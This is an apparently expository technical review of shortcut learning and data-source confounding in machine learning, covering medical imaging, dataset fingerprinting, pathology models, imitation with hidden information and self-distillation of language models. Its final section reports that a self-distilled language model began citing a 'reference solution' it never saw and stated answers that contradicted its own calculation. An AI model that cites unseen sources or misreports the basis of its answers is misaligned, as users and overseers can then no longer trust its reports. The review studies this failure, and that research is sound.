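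An in-distribution test accurately measures ordinary loss if the hospital variable is withheld, as it will be in later use. It doesn't detect the risk of a fall like the one from 80% to 20% when the two hospitals swapped disease rates. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives an example with pictures of stars and moons. A classifier could sort them by shape, by the number of white pixels or by the object's location, and all three rules worked on both the training data and the matching test data. An ordinary network learned to use location. Only a test on pictures drawn differently, for example with objects of random size or in new places, could have distinguished between the rules.

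Scores collected after deployment can mislead for the same reason. Lalletti and Teso (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Concept Drift*, point out that when a model relies heavily on a spurious link, its error rate stays roughly constant while the link lasts, whatever happens to the other features. If the disease changed so that the sign no longer indicated it, the classifier that follows the mark would still be right 80% of the time, and anyone monitoring its accuracy would miss the change. They added a spurious link to a standard stream of 40,000 examples in which the correct rule changes three times. With two of the three simple models they tried, an existing detector found at most one of the changes. The experiments were small, and the link was artificial.

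A developer can learn more from the errors by separating them by source. In the two-hospital example, ordinary loss is spread evenly. The sign-only classifier misses 30% of sick patients and raises false alarms for 30% of healthy ones at both hospitals. The classifier that follows the mark makes only false alarms at A and only misses at B. *No Fair Lunch* (2023), a paper on bias in medical imaging, describes the same pattern. A model trained where disease rates differ unfairly between groups will underdiagnose or overdiagnose some of them where that difference is absent. In the two-hospital example, the pattern already appears in the training data, before any shift, as 100 false alarms at A and 100 misses at B. It shows that the model uses the hospital, but not whether the disease rates will stay the same.

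Removing the hospital's name also makes a well-trained model less confident, and its probabilities of 70% and 30% reflect that. A model with a false dependence stays confident when it is wrong. After the reversal, the two-hospital model gives its chosen answer an average probability of 73% but is right 20% of the time. Schuler and Schuler report that, in the mouse-skull collection, a network assigned a mutant probability above 0.99 to most of the normal mice it misclassified as mutants.

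Collecting more data of the same kind fixes neither problem, but it affects them differently. With ordinary loss, more scans bring a model closer to 0.881 bits, the lowest loss the sign allows, and going lower requires a new measurement. With a false dependence, more scans from the same two hospitals give a more precise estimate of rates that will not hold at test time. In the optimization experiment, Tanaka and colleagues doubled the training set with new problems of the original kind, and R² on the stretched problems stayed at or below 0.27. When they instead added stretched copies of the training problems, R² for the model with all 59 features rose from 0.24 to 0.58. The stretched copies broke the link between the unreliable features and the answer, which the new problems of the original kind had left intact.

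### Overfitting, other shifts and leakage

Overfitting also produces a model that scores well in development and badly later. An overfitted model has learned coincidences in its training examples, such as a patient with an unusual combination of age and weight who happened to be sick. Fresh examples from the same hospitals don't share those coincidences, so an in-distribution test exposes the problem and more training data reduces it. The scanner mark, however, predicts the disease just as well in held-out scans as in the training scans.

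Label shift can also happen over time. If an epidemic raised the disease rate to 80% everywhere, the sign would still appear in 70% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones. The developer could correct the sign-only model with Bayes' rule, which would raise its 70% prediction to 90.3%. In the reversal, the disease rate falls at hospital A and rises at hospital B, but the overall rate stays at 50%, so a correction based on the overall rate would change nothing. Within each hospital, however, the reversal is a label shift, and a developer who knew each hospital's new rate could correct the predictions there.

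Covariate shift would occur if hospital A came to supply nine-tenths of the scans while both hospitals kept their disease rates. The chance of disease given a scan from A with the sign would still be 90.3%, and the model that uses the mark would remain correct. In a provenance shift, the chance of disease given the same scan changes.

Target leakage is the easiest of these problems to confuse with a false dependence, because both give a model information that looks more useful during development than it will be after deployment. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". Usually, the leaked input would not exist at the time of the prediction. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* examines models that predict what will happen during a hospital stay using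 diagnostic codes finalized only after the patient leaves. A model predicting death in hospital could therefore receive the code for brain death. *bioLeak* (2026), a paper on software for finding leaks, gives similar examples, such as a billing code, procedure or medication that follows from the diagnosis.

The scanner mark is on the image before anyone makes a prediction, and it will be on next year's images too, so it is not a leak in this sense. Checking the date of every input would catch the brain-death code but miss the mark, because the mark's relation to the disease changes. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide to testing methods, defines leakage in terms of the target population and intended use as well as the prediction time, which makes the two problems more similar.

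Some authors use "leakage" even more broadly. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) lists eight types of leakage and collects reports of it in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. One type is the use of an illegitimate input, such as blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure. Another is a test set that does not represent the population the claim is about, and the examples include pneumonia models that did not carry over from one hospital to another. Under this definition, a false dependence on the source that inflates a reported score is a form of leakage. The narrower meaning is more useful here because the repairs differ. A developer can delete an input that will not exist at test time, but usually can't remove the signs of which hospital produced a scan.

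One dataset can have both faults. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a collection in which the positive and negative cases come mostly from separate sources and the patients are numbered source by source. A model can then learn that low patient numbers tend to mean disease. *OncoTraj* (2026), a benchmark for predicting when lung cancers become resistant to a drug, reports finding the two faults one after the other. Its early models had an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.92, but two of the inputs included test results from after the moment of prediction. Removing those results brought the AUC down to chance, partly because almost every patient's cancer eventually progressed and the label left little to predict. With a better label and no leak, the AUC was 0.680 on data from mixed sources.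 Within a single source it was 0.596, with a confidence interval that included 0.5, the value for guessing. The models had still been helped by differences between sources after the leak was removed.

### When using the source is right

The hospital can still be a useful input. If A remains a specialist center, a model that ignores the hospital loses 10 percentage points of accuracy and gains nothing. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove a similar point about methods that remove information about a patient's group from what a network learns. Such a method has an effect only if an ordinary network would have used the information, which means that the information helps to predict the label in the training data. The method is harmless only if the information does not help at test time. If the training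 and test data come from the same distribution, a method that has an effect therefore can't be harmless. Removing the information makes sense only for someone who expects the link between group and label to change or does not want the model to use it.

As calculated earlier, using the hospital improves accuracy as long as the share of patients who are sick stays above 70% at A and below 30% at B. For log loss, the limits are about 66% and 34%. Suppose the only possibilities were the training rates and a full reversal. Using the hospital would reduce log loss by 0.236 bits at the training rates and increase it by 0.795 bits after a reversal, so it would help on average if the chance of a reversal were below 23%. A developer who cares most about the worst case would want that chance to be lower.

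How the model identifies the hospital also affects whether staff can correct it. When the hospital is an explicit input with its own disease rate, staff can update the rate as new diagnoses come in. If A's rate fell to 20%, updating it would lower the prediction for a scan from A with the sign from 90.3% to 36.8%. Updating both hospitals' rates after the reversal would return the log loss to 0.645 bits. A network that infers the hospital from the mark has no separate rate to update. It can also apply A's old rate to a new hospital that uses the same scanner.

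The decision requires knowledge beyond the data. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) argues that every method for measuring or reducing bias rests on causal assumptions, including ethical ones about which causal paths from group to label a model should keep. Jones and colleagues add that disease rates can legitimately differ between populations, and that an expert in the field has to judge each case.

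The purpose of a prediction can rule out using the data's source as a predictor, even when the rates at each source are stable. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish engineering, where a model is part of a product, from science, where its performance is evidence for a claim. A clinic may reasonably use the hospital each scan came from to decide which scans a radiologist should read first. But a researcher who cites a network's accuracy as evidence that a gene changes the shape of the skull can't let the network use the study that supplied each mouse, because the accuracy would then be evidence about the studies.

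## Evidence from models trained on pooled hospitals and datasets

A spurious link between data source and label does harm only if the input reveals the source, the model uses it, and the link later changes. Many studies have shown that networks can recognize where data came from. Fewer have shown that a model trained for another purpose used the source, or that using it made predictions worse.

### Naming the dataset

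In 2011, the computer-vision researchers Torralba and Efros ran an experiment called "Name That Dataset", in which they pooled images from several research datasets and trained a model to identify which dataset each image came from. Liu and He recount in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) that the model was highly accurate, and that models trained on one dataset did poorly on others. Over the next decade, researchers built larger and more varied datasets, partly to reduce these differences between datasets.

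Liu and He repeated the experiment with modern networks and three of the newer datasets. YFCC contains photographs from Flickr, while CC and DataComp contain captioned images from across the web. After training on a million images from each dataset, a network correctly classified 84.7% of held-out images by dataset, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the usual number, was right 72.4% of the time.

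As a control, Liu and He drew several "datasets" at random from a single one. A network could learn to tell these apart only by memorizing images, which became impossible as the number of images grew. They also trained a network on the pooled images without dataset labels, then froze it and fitted a linear classifier to its output. The classifier identified the correct dataset about 78% of the time, so a network can encode the source of its images even when it isn't trained to.

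*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) traces some of the differences to how people collected the images. YFCC has many outdoor scenes and people because Flickr users tend to upload personal photos and landscapes. The web datasets contain more graphics, such as advertisements. DataComp's images show fewer different objects, possibly because its builders kept images that resembled those in ImageNet.

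Networks can also identify which dataset a passage of text came from. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, studied language-model training datasets that were all drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Three of them, C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, had also been filtered in similar ways, yet a network choosing among the three identified the source of 74.8% of passages. When the choice was only between C4 and FineWeb, the network was right for 88% of passages and two machine-learning researchers were right for 63%.

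No single feature explained this result. When Mansour and Heckel had a language model rewrite the passages from C4 and FineWeb while keeping their format, accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 83.2%. When they also told it to avoid most formatting, accuracy fell to 66.0%. A classifier trained on the original datasets could even identify, from a language model's output, which dataset that model had been trained on.

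These experiments show that a model can identify the source of its data, but not that a model trained for a different task would use the source or do worse as a result. Mansour and Heckel also found that pooling these easily distinguished datasets helped. They trained a small language model on each of seven datasets and another on an equal mixture, using the same total amount of text each time. They compared the models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the mixture model had a perplexity of 42.7, compared with 44.6 for the best single-dataset model. On Paloma, a test covering many kinds of text, the perplexities were 41.2 and 42.2. Each single-dataset model was still the best at predicting text from its own dataset, and the mixture model was second.

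### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest radiographs: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. According to labels derived from radiologists' reports, pneumonia was present in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's radiographs but only 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. Most of Mount Sinai's images were of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labeled Mount Sinai's images also counted reports as positive when they mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

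A network trained to identify the hospital system an image came from correctly classified 99.95% of NIH's test images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.59% of Indiana's. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have hidden the source, because when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

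Within Mount Sinai, a network could also separate inpatient radiographs from emergency ones, making no errors on 6,254 test images. Zech and colleagues later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was also more common among inpatients (41.1%) than among emergency patients (32.8%). Training and testing at one hospital therefore doesn't guarantee a single source of data.

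They then trained a network to detect pneumonia on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from both hospitals, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The combined figure could exceed both because 91% of the radiographs with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of those without it. AUC measures how often a patient with pneumonia is ranked above one without it. In most of these pairs, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so ranking Mount Sinai's patients higher raised the AUC. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by hospital had an AUC of 0.861.

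To test directly whether networks used the hospital, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia always affected 5% of patients overall, but its rate at each hospital varied:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
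| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks did better on an in-distribution test as the difference between the hospitals' pneumonia rates grew. Pneumonia had not become easier to see, so the improvement is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The evidence of harm is weaker. Scores at Indiana fell as the imbalance grew, but Indiana had only 39 radiographs with pneumonia, and the 95% confidence intervals for the most unequal set (0.552–0.730) and the balanced set (0.645–0.819) overlap.

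The pooled network from the main experiment also had a higher AUC at Indiana (0.815) than the networks trained only on Mount Sinai (0.756) or only on NIH (0.725). The intervals for these AUCs overlap too, but the result suggests that pooling can inflate a test score and still produce a better model for a new hospital. The network may have learned more about pneumonia from the extra images while also learning to recognize the hospital because pneumonia rates differed.

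The networks trained at one hospital also did worse at the other. AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.695 when the NIH network was tested on Mount Sinai's images, and from 0.802 to 0.717 when the Mount Sinai network was tested on NIH's. These networks could not have learned a difference in disease rates between the two hospitals, because each was trained on images from only one. A drop at a new hospital can have other causes, such as different patients or labeling rules, so it doesn't prove that a model used information about which hospital an image came from.

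### When more hospitals help and when they hurt

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, ran a more systematic test of adding a hospital, using four public collections of 100,000 to 243,000 chest radiographs each. For each of nine labels, they trained one network on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second. They tested both networks on new images from both collections and measured worst-group accuracy. Adding the second collection made the training data more like the test data, yet worst-group accuracy fell in 47 of 108 comparisons (44%), and in 51% when they kept the total number of training images the same.

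To find out why, they checked whether the networks' errors matched those of a rule that predicts disease from the hospital alone, like the classifier that relied on the scanner mark. In 37 of the 47 cases where worst-group accuracy fell, the network trained on two hospitals became more accurate on patients for whom this rule is right and less accurate on the rest. Learning to recognize the disease better should not have reduced accuracy on either group.

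This is good evidence that networks lost accuracy by using the hospital to predict disease, although it is less direct than an experiment that changes only the disease rates. The drops in accuracy were more common when the added hospital had a smaller share of sick patients. Training on a smaller share of sick patients could also lead a network to predict disease less often at every hospital, which might explain some of the lost accuracy.

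The effect also depended on the disease. Adding a hospital almost always improved worst-group accuracy for detecting an enlarged heart but often reduced it for pneumonia, even though the rates of both conditions varied widely between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to detect, so a network has less need for clues about the hospital. Those clues were available in either case, since the internal features of networks trained only to detect disease often separated hospitals perfectly, including hospitals that were not in the training data.

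In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) used intensive care records from 12 US hospitals to predict which patients would die. Adding records from another hospital sometimes improved the predictions and sometimes worsened them. With logistic regression, adding one hospital's records raised AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital but lowered it by 0.01 at a third.

To decide which hospitals' data to add, Shen and colleagues then trained a classifier to distinguish each candidate hospital's records from those of the hospital where they wanted to use the model. They preferred the candidates that were hardest to distinguish. At one hospital, a model trained on local records had an AUC of 0.842. Adding the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, but accuracy for the worst-off subgroup of patients fell from 75% to 50%, which they think was probably due to small samples. Adding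 the three least similar hospitals lowered the AUC to 0.826. These results show that pooling can help or hurt, but they don't show whether the models used the hospital's identity.

### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research teams trained networks on radiographs that came from one source for infected patients and a different source for other people. As in Schuler and Schuler's mouse-skull collection, anything that revealed the source also revealed the label. Several teams took their comparison images from children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were mostly adults, so a network could have distinguished the groups by lung size.

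In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) trained a network on COVID-19 X-rays from a hospital in Hannover, Germany, and pre-pandemic NIH X-rays of patients with other kinds of pneumonia. They cropped the images to the area around the lungs to remove dates, letters and other marks near the edges. The network's AUC was 1.00 on held-out images from the same two sources but 0.38, worse than guessing, on images from other sources.

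The two figures together strongly suggest that the network used the source and that this hurt its performance. Ben Ahmed and colleagues doubt that any method could perfectly separate COVID-19 from other pneumonia using the lungs alone. If the network had merely failed to learn the signs of COVID-19, its AUC would be expected to be near 0.5. An AUC well below that suggests that the features it had linked to COVID-19 were more common among the new pneumonia images than among the new COVID-19 images.

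They then trained a network on two datasets from the same regional health system in Valencia, Spain, which the same team had prepared in the same way. Its AUC was 0.96 on those sources and 0.63 on others. Reducing the differences between sources seems to have helped, but a large gap remained.

Ben Ahmed and colleagues also continued training the first network with 80 COVID-19 images from one new source and 80 pneumonia images from another. Its accuracy on those two sources improved, but each source still supplied only one label, so the network could have improved by learning to recognize the two new sources. Their analysis of which parts of the images influenced its decisions was inconclusive.

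In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used methods that explain a network's predictions and also concluded that COVID-19 detectors relied on confounders. The detectors failed at new hospitals, but they warn that passing a test on external data isn't enough to establish that a model relies on signs of the disease. Zech and colleagues give an example of how a model could pass for the wrong reason. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network could learn to look for the tube. It might then do well at every hospital that uses chest tubes but miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

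*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for shortcuts in datasets, using networks that each test for one kind. These networks could distinguish positive from negative cases by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists. They found no such differences in three datasets curated by medical professionals. COVIDx therefore contained an easy shortcut, but the result does not show that any particular COVID-19 detector used it.

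### The robustness index in pathology

More recent work examines pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on tissue images, usually without labels. Such a model turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and images it treats as similar get similar embeddings. Researchers then train small classifiers on the embeddings, for example to recognize types of cancer. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, so an embedding can reflect the medical center as well as the disease.

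De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced a robustness index to measure which of the two matters more. For every image, they find the 50 images with the closest embeddings. The index is

(number of neighbors with the same cancer type) / (number of neighbors from the same center),

with both counts added up over all images before dividing. Suppose that one image's 50 neighbors are as follows:

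| | Same center | Another center |
|---|---|---|
| Same cancer type | 25 | 5 |
| Another cancer type | 15 | 5 |

Thirty neighbors share the cancer type and 40 share the center, so the index for this image would be 30/40 = 0.75. A value below 1 means that the center influences which images are close together more than the cancer type does.

PathoROB, a later benchmark, uses the same name for a different calculation, which Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens describe in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (2026). This calculation ignores the 25 neighbors that share both properties and the 5 that share neither, because they don't show which property made the images neighbors. The index is the share of the remaining neighbors that have the same cancer type, which here is 5/(5 + 15) = 0.25. This version runs from 0 to 1, and the two influences are equal at 0.5 rather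 than 1. A score of 0.8 is therefore good on PathoROB's scale but poor on de Jong and colleagues'.

De Jong and colleagues applied their index to ten models, using 2,000 images from five cancer types and five centers. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Simple classifiers trained on the ten models' embeddings predicted the center correctly for 93–99% of images, but the cancer type for only 69–83%.

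They also examined mistakes by a classifier that gives each image the most common cancer type among its neighbors. For the two cancer types with images from all five centers, they looked at the neighbors that had caused each wrong answer. If the center had no influence, about one-fifth of these neighbors would come from the same center as the misclassified image. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. So the classifier relied on the center, which contributed to its errors even at centers that had supplied training images.

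Kömen and colleagues created PathoROB and used it to evaluate twenty models. Ebbert and Della Corte report in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) that the models' robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and that none was fully robust. Models pretrained on more data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692.

Ebbert and Della Corte found that embeddings can also reveal which slide an image patch came from. They tested seven models on nine prostate biopsies from nine patients at one institution. Classifiers identified the correct slide for 81–90% of small patches, compared with 11% for guessing. Tissue grading was 20–27 percentage points less accurate on a new slide than on other parts of the training slides, though real differences between patients could account for some of that gap. Slides were easiest to identify from the embeddings of HistoEncoder, a model trained on prostate tissue,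 but those embeddings also gave the most accurate grading on new slides.

### Robustness as a distribution

A single score can hide many images for which the center still outweighs the diagnosis. Grisi and colleagues also found in July 2026 that PathoROB's index left out most of the images in Camelyon, one of its main datasets, which contains lymph-node tissue from five Dutch centers. The index left them out because only 10–46% of images, depending on the model, had any neighbor that shared the diagnosis or the center but not both.

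They proposed a margin that gives every image its own score. Let a be the average distance from an image to the five nearest images with the same diagnosis from other centers. Let b be the average distance to the five nearest images with a different diagnosis from the same center. The margin is

(b − a) / (b + a).

It is positive if the images that share the diagnosis are closer. If b is 1.5 times a, for example, the margin is 0.2.

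On Camelyon, the median margins of 20 models ranged from −0.44 to 0.20. Virchow2 and CONCH shared the highest median, but their margins were zero or negative for 12.9% and 22.5% of images, respectively. Across all models, this share ranged from 9.2% to 99.3%. On each of three datasets, every model had a negative average margin on its worst tenth of images, so even the best models had a group of images for which the center dominated.

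Grisi and colleagues then tested whether a low margin predicts a loss of accuracy. They trained simple classifiers on each model's embeddings while gradually strengthening the link between center and diagnosis in the training data. Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.88–0.93 on the three datasets when the test images came from centers in the training data, and 0.64–0.85 when they came from new centers. The classifiers had therefore relied on the center, which reduced their accuracy, although the researchers had created the link between center and diagnosis themselves.

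Fine-tuning can make a model's embeddings depend less on the medical center. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, fine-tuned ten models to make their embeddings less sensitive to scanners and stains. The average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and Phikon-v2's rose from 0.47 to 0.81. Before fine-tuning, clusters of Phikon-v2's embeddings on Camelyon partly matched the medical centers and were unrelated to whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards, the clusters largely matched the presence of cancer and were almost unrelated to the center, even though none of the five centers had supplied images for fine-tuning.

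The models also improved slightly on other tasks, on average. The mean correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on 63 whole-slide tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) reported that every model it covered gained between 0.048 and 0.366 on PathoROB. However, Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the index describes embeddings and doesn't directly measure how well a model predicts outcomes such as survival when the hospital changes.

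## When the demonstrator or teacher knew what the model cannot see

The networks trained on pooled hospital data learned from labeled images, and the missing variable was where each image came from. A model can also learn by copying a person's actions, which may have depended on information the model never receives.

Suppose a doctor decides whether to treat each of the 1,000 patients in the two-hospital example. The doctor sees both the scan and a blood test that detects the disease perfectly, and so treats all the sick patients and no others. A developer then trains a model to copy these decisions from the scan alone, with the scanner mark cropped out.

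Of the 500 patients whose scans show the sign, 350 are sick, so the doctor treated 70% of them. The model can't determine which 70% from the scans. Suppose it matches the doctor's behavior as closely as it can and draws each decision at random from its probabilities, as language models usually do with words. It then also treats 70% of the patients with the sign, but picks them at random, so its decision is right for 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them. It is also right for 58% of patients without the sign. A model that treated everyone with the sign and nobody else would be right 70% of the time. The drop from the doctor's 100% to 70% is ordinary performance loss from not having the blood test. The further drop to 58% comes from copying how often the doctor treated such patients instead of doing what works best without the test.

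The doctor's records also lack some actions that the model needs. The doctor already had every patient's blood test, so the records never show anyone ordering one, although ordering one may be the best decision for a model that has only the scan. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of methods that train language models with extra information, describes a general result by Weihs and colleagues that when a teacher acts on information the student lacks, the student learns an average over that information, which can lead to provably poor decisions. Weihs and colleagues call this shortfall an imitation gap.

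### The prize-or-frog problem

Copying can also give a model false beliefs about its situation. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows this with a game. There are two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. Let Θ be the number of the prize box, A the box the player opens and O what the player finds. An expert who knows Θ always opens the prize box. The model learns from records of many games that include A and O but not Θ.

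In those records, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the expert opens box 1, a model can therefore correctly predict with probability 1 that the prize is inside.

Now the model plays the game itself. It has no idea where the prize is, so it follows the records and picks a box at random. Suppose it opens box 1 and treats this choice as it would treat the expert's. Bayes' rule then gives

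P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1.

In the denominator, 1 is the probability that the expert would open box 1 when the prize is in box 1, and 0 is the probability that the expert would open box 1 when the prize is in box 2. The model now predicts the prize with probability 1, and it would have done the same after opening box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake self-delusion.

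The expert's choice was evidence about Θ because Θ caused it. The model's choice was random, so it is evidence of nothing. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written do(A = 1), which removes the influence of Θ on A and leaves the probability of each location at 1/2:

P(prize | do(A = 1)) = P(prize | Θ = 1, A = 1) × P(Θ = 1) + P(prize | Θ = 2, A = 1) × P(Θ = 2) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

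Θ is a common cause of the expert's choice and the outcome, just as exercise was a common cause of weight and heart disease in the earlier example. The link between choice and outcome disappears when something other than Θ determines the choice. Even if the expert picked the right box only 90% of the time, a model that conditioned on its own choice would predict the prize with probability 0.9, when the right answer would still be 1/2.

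The model that copied the doctor can make the same mistake, because every patient the doctor treated was sick. If the model treats a patient who has the sign and then predicts the next entry in their record, it will predict a confirmed diagnosis with certainty, although the chance of disease is still 70%.

Records of A and O aren't enough to determine which calculation the model should use. Suppose a host waits for the player to open a box and then slips the prize into it. The records would be the same, but the model would be right to expect the prize, because its choice determines where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues stress that working out the effect of an intervention requires knowing what causes what.

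In a longer task, a model can treat each of its own actions as an intervention and each response from the outside world as ordinary evidence. Its choice to open box 1 is not evidence of where the prize is, but finding a frog there means the prize is in box 2. Under broad conditions, a model that updates its beliefs this way eventually acts as the expert would.

### When the model can recover what the expert knew

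If the model observes Θ before it chooses, the two calculations agree, because its choice adds no information about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues add that the problem shrinks when the model's observations implicitly contain the missing variable. For the model that learned to drive from silent video, the ambulance's flashing lights in the mirror could make up for the missing siren. The more reliable the clue, the smaller the error. If a scratch on the lid pointed to the right box 90% of the time, a model that followed it would find the prize 90% of the time, so a prediction of certain success would be off by 10 percentage points instead of 50.

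Robert and Qader draw a similar lesson from *Learning by Cheating*, a robotics project in which one driving program received the exact layout of the road and the cars around it, and a second program learned to imitate the first from camera images. The imitation worked because the images showed most of what the first program had received directly. They conclude that giving a teacher extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct that information at test time, and harmful if the student has to presuppose or memorize it.

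That rule needs another condition when the missing variable is the source of the data. Inferring a missing variable, such as the hospital from a scan, is safe only if the variable has the same relationship to the right answer at test time as in training. The position of the car ahead meets this condition, but the hospital may not, because its disease rate can change.

### Reports that mention absent scans

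Radiology reports are a common case in text. Radiologists often compare a new scan with an older one and write, for example, that the fluid around a lung has decreased. A model trained on single images and their reports receives the comparison but not the older scan. In 2022, Ramesh and colleagues studied report-writing models that refer to earlier scans they never received.

Ordinary training encourages this. Suppose 40% of the training reports compare the scan with an earlier one, and the image contains no information about which reports do. The model that best fits these data will include a comparison in 40% of its reports, including some for patients who have never had a scan before.

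Self-delusion can then make the error worse. In the training reports, a radiologist who wrote "compared with the previous scan" had looked at both images, so the finding that followed was usually reliable. When the model writes those words, it has only one image, but it continues as if someone had compared two and may report that a shadow is "unchanged".

### A language model that learns from a copy of itself

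The better-informed author can also be another copy of the same model. Developers often train language models to reason by giving them problems with checkable answers and rewarding correct solutions. This is slow, because a single reward has to cover hundreds of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time. A larger model could instead act as a teacher and evaluate every token, but it is expensive to run. In early 2026, two groups independently proposed replacing the larger teacher with a copy of the student that also receives help, such as the solution. The method is called on-policy self-distillation. Robert and Qader describe how it works:

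1. The student receives a problem, such as 3 × 4, and writes an attempt. The original version limits attempts to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher receives the problem, the solution and the student's attempt. It writes nothing. At each position in the attempt, it calculates how likely every possible next token is, given the solution and the student's text up to that point.
3. The training program compares the teacher's probabilities at each position with the student's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all tokens v of P_T(v) × log₂[P_T(v) / P_S(v)], where P_T is the teacher's probability and P_S the student's. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match.
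4. The program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average divergence. This makes a token more likely wherever the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did. In the original version, the teacher's weights stay fixed.

After training, the student has to solve problems without the solution.

"On-policy" means that the student learns from its own attempts rather than the teacher's. In the prize-or-frog game, this would prevent the false certainty. The student would open box 1 without knowing where the prize was, and the teacher would predict a prize in half of the games and a frog in the other half, so the student would learn the correct probability of 1/2. If self-distillation does harm, it must therefore be for a different reason.

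### The part of the loss that training cannot remove

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, proposed an explanation in April 2026. Let X be the problem, R the solution that the teacher receives and Yₜ the next token. The context consists of X and the tokens that the student has already written. Since the student doesn't have R, the best it can do is match the average of the teacher's predictions over all the solutions that the teacher might have received. Yang and colleagues define the ideal loss as the student's divergence from this averaged teacher. They prove that

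training loss = ideal loss + I(Yₜ; R | context).

The last term is the conditional mutual information between the teacher's next token and the solution.

The result follows from log(P_T / P_S) = log(P_T / P̄) + log(P̄ / P_S), where P̄ is the averaged teacher. Averaging over the teacher's tokens and the possible solutions turns the first term into the mutual information and the second into the ideal loss.

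For example, suppose a student could solve an equation either by factoring or by completing the square, and the reference solution is equally likely to use either method. The teacher always begins with "Factor" if its solution uses factoring and with "Complete" if its solution completes the square. The averaged teacher gives each word a probability of 1/2. If the student does the same, its ideal loss is zero. But its training loss is log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit whichever solution the teacher has, because the student doesn't have access to that solution. If the student instead gave "Factor" a probability of 90%, the training loss would average 1.74 bits, which is an ideal loss of 0.74 bits plus the same 1 bit of mutual information.

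That bit measures the loss that comes from not seeing the solution, as the mutual information did for the missing hospital name. The training loss can't fall below it, but a student that reaches this limit has learned everything it can from the teacher without seeing the solution. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why further training would make the student worse.

### Citing an invisible solution

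Yang and colleagues report that it does get worse. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that takes images and text, on difficult reasoning problems. In one example, the model had to compare a sample's average price with the population's. Its input contained no reference solution, but it assumed that the sample had nine prices because "the reference solution" used nine values. It later wrote that the reference solution's answer was "No", which contradicted its own calculation.

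Such mentions became steadily more common over 100 training steps. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined. The divergence between teacher and student fell briefly and then returned to about its starting level, whereas it fell steadily when the student learned from a separate teacher that received the same input. Despite the decline in accuracy, the self-distilled model averaged 52.5% across five benchmarks, compared with 51.5% before training.

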